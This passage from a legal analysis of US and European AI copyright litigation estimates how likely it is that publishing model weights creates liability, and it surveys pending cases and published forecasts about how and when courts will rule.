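Part of the reason is that halving a small risk can't change much. The risk is small because *Cox* ended liability based on knowledge alone. Before that ruling, a cautious lawyer might have put it at 30 percent, which would lower the publisher's chance of escaping liability from 53 to 39 percent. Anyone who expects lower courts to read *Cox* narrowly should raise the risk estimate.

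The same inputs give a rough estimate of how much precautions would help. A developer that trains on ordinary web text, skips testing and doesn't promote copying could publish lawfully in 56 percent of cases. Thorough testing would raise that to 70 percent if it caught everything, and using licensed data would remove most of the remaining risk. If a publisher trained its model in China, an American court would mainly consider the later questions, so the publisher would avoid liability in about 76 percent of cases even without testing. That figure is somewhat too high, because a judge who thought training unfair would be unlikely to excuse publication.

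The calculation has two other weaknesses. It treats the answers as independent, but a judge who finds training highly transformative will probably be more willing to allow publication too. And the 50 percent combines a legal question, whether weights can be a copy at all, with a factual one, whether the model memorized much of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B almost certainly memorized much of *Harry Potter*, but the evidence so far suggests that it did not memorize much of *Sandman Slim*. A publisher that faces many plaintiffs has to worry about the book its model memorized best, so for a large and carelessly trained model the 50 percent is probably too low.

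### What the pending cases could settle

The OpenAI litigation in New York should produce the next major ruling on training. Judge Stein allowed the 56 outside briefs on November 6, 2026, the same day the parties' final replies were due under a schedule from March. That schedule included no hearing date (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*). The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

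The Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither side, may be a better guide to how Stein could rule than the 20 supportive briefs that OpenAI has published excerpts from. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training the models behind ChatGPT likely fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. A ruling along those lines would suit publishers of weights, because they don't run the service that fetches the pages.

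In California, Judge Eumi Lee is considering whether Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. The music publishers say the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta don't apply, because the plaintiffs in those cases showed no infringing output, whereas Claude reproduced lyrics on request (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the publishers' own agents prompted many of those outputs. It also quotes Universal Music telling investors in March that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026), which makes it harder for the publishers to argue that AI-written songs are diluting their market.

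The publishers argued that Anthropic's fair use defense fails because the company had said it had no particular need for their lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Six weeks later, the Third Circuit reasoned similarly against Ross, a legal search start-up that had copied headnotes it did not need.

At a daylong hearing on October 21, Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defense and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). She was less patient at a second hearing later that month, where she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She may therefore rule separately on training, mash-ups and verbatim lyrics. In early November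 a California judge dismissed the publishers' newer suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but let them amend it (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

The lyrics case could also affect users' liability. Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and the publishers have dropped their secondary claims. If Lee agrees with Anthropic, the publishers could sue only the users over those outputs, and a closed developer would be about as well protected as a company that gives its weights away. According to Mishcon de Reya, Midjourney, which runs an image generator, similarly argues in its own case that it only assists in creating images at its users' direction.

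Ross asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear its case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). They refused on December 2, and Ross's lawyer said it would go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). Ross has 90 days from the refusal to file. If the justices took the case, they would probably not decide it before 2028. They may well decline, because they accept few cases and because Ross's system generated no text. In March they turned down a case about whether a work made entirely by AI can have a copyright (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*), though that is weak evidence of whether they would take a case about AI training.

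The two San Francisco rulings on fair use won't reach an appeals court soon. Anthropic settled, and no early appeal of the ruling for Meta is under way, according to a July scorecard by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah. Kadrey and the other authors are still suing Meta over its torrent uploads, which bear on whether publication can be excused. *LLM / Copyright*, an unsigned briefing page, lists a February 25, 2027 hearing on motions that could decide the remaining claims. McKool Smith reports that the authors also asked to add a contributory infringement claim over the uploads. After *Cox*, they would have to prove that Meta intended others to infringe.

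The American case to watch on whether weights contain a copy is the artists' suit against Stability AI, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025) listed a hearing for November 4, 2026, on deciding the case without a trial, but dates in these cases often slip, as when the lyrics hearing moved from July to October.

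European judges may rule before American ones on whether a model itself infringes copyright. OpenAI's appeal in Munich was undecided in August, Suno's judgment was not yet final, and Getty has permission to appeal in London on whether Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy. Most of the American motions instead concern what the developer did to make the model.

### Published forecasts

Lawyers have been more willing to predict how courts will rule on training than when. In February 2026, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues. It thought final answers were unlikely that year. The firm has defended OpenAI, so its reading of the consensus isn't neutral, but it was right about the timing. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions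 in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) expected a "defining year", with motions due in August in the OpenAI litigation and later in the cases against Google, Stability AI and NVIDIA.

Forecasting sites publish probabilities, mostly on narrower questions. On March 25, 2026, traders on the betting exchange Kalshi put a 26 percent chance on the Supreme Court agreeing to hear an AI copyright case before 2027, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the Supreme Court hear a case about AI and copyright law* (2026). The Court is now very unlikely to grant Ross's petition before then, because less than a month remains and the justices usually take months to decide whether to hear a case.

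Forecasters on Metaculus (2025) gave a 33.2 percent chance that the studios' suit against Midjourney would end in a settlement and a 20.1 percent chance that Disney and Universal would win at least $50 million. In Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), another group of 104 forecasters gave a 15.5 percent chance that a US court would order a company to pay $100 million or more over training data before 2026. That question closed in October 2025, a month after a judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's settlement, so most of the forecasters presumably didn't expect a settlement to count as an order.

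David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, expects a longer process. All-In Predictions (2025), an unofficial log of his podcast, records his prediction that appeals courts will disagree, the Supreme Court will settle the matter and Congress will then pass "a legislative fix". None of these forecasts covers whether weights are copies or whether a company may publish them, so they help little with the middle two inputs in the calculation.

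### How the questions could stay open

A settlement is probably the most likely way for a big case to end without an answer. If Stein rules against OpenAI, the minimum statutory award on 10.8 million works would be about $8.1 billion, assuming the publishers registered them all in time and proved infringement of each. OpenAI would have a strong reason to settle for less before trial, and the publishers would have a reason to accept, because an appeals court might reverse the ruling. Anthropic and the authors who sued it made that kind of bargain, so no appeals court will review Judge Alsup's reasoning.

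A run of settlements would help large companies more than small publishers of weights. The companies would get legal releases for their past conduct, and perhaps licenses too. A university would still not know whether it could publish weights. Plaintiffs also keep filing new suits, including eight in November 2026 (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

Congress could settle the training question and leave the others open. A law declaring that training is fair use would help OpenAI greatly, since its models stay on its own servers. Unless the law also covered the finished model, Meta would still have to argue about whether Llama's weights contain *Harry Potter* and whether it may distribute them. The White House has asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts, so even the narrower law seems unlikely soon. Legislation is contentious in Australia too, where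 Harfield notes growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal.

National courts could also disagree permanently. If American judges excuse publication and the Munich appeals court confirms that models contain song lyrics, a company in California could lawfully post weights that a company in Berlin could not. The California company could try to block German downloads, but copies would reach Germany within days. A cautious company would follow the strictest country it does business in, while a small lab with no presence in Germany might ignore the Munich ruling. The same conflict could arise within the United States if the Ninth Circuit eventually disagrees with the Third, since people in both circuits can use the same download page.

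Judges can also skip a question they don't need to answer. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held copies and ruled on fair use. In its 2021 ruling for Google, the Supreme Court likewise assumed that the Java code was copyrightable and decided only whether copying it was fair. It wrote that it should "not answer more than is necessary", a line that the law professor Edward Lee (2025) quoted to a Senate committee while urging caution on AI. If the justices take Ross's case, they won't need to mention weights, because Thomson Reuters sued over copied headnotes and Ross never published a model.
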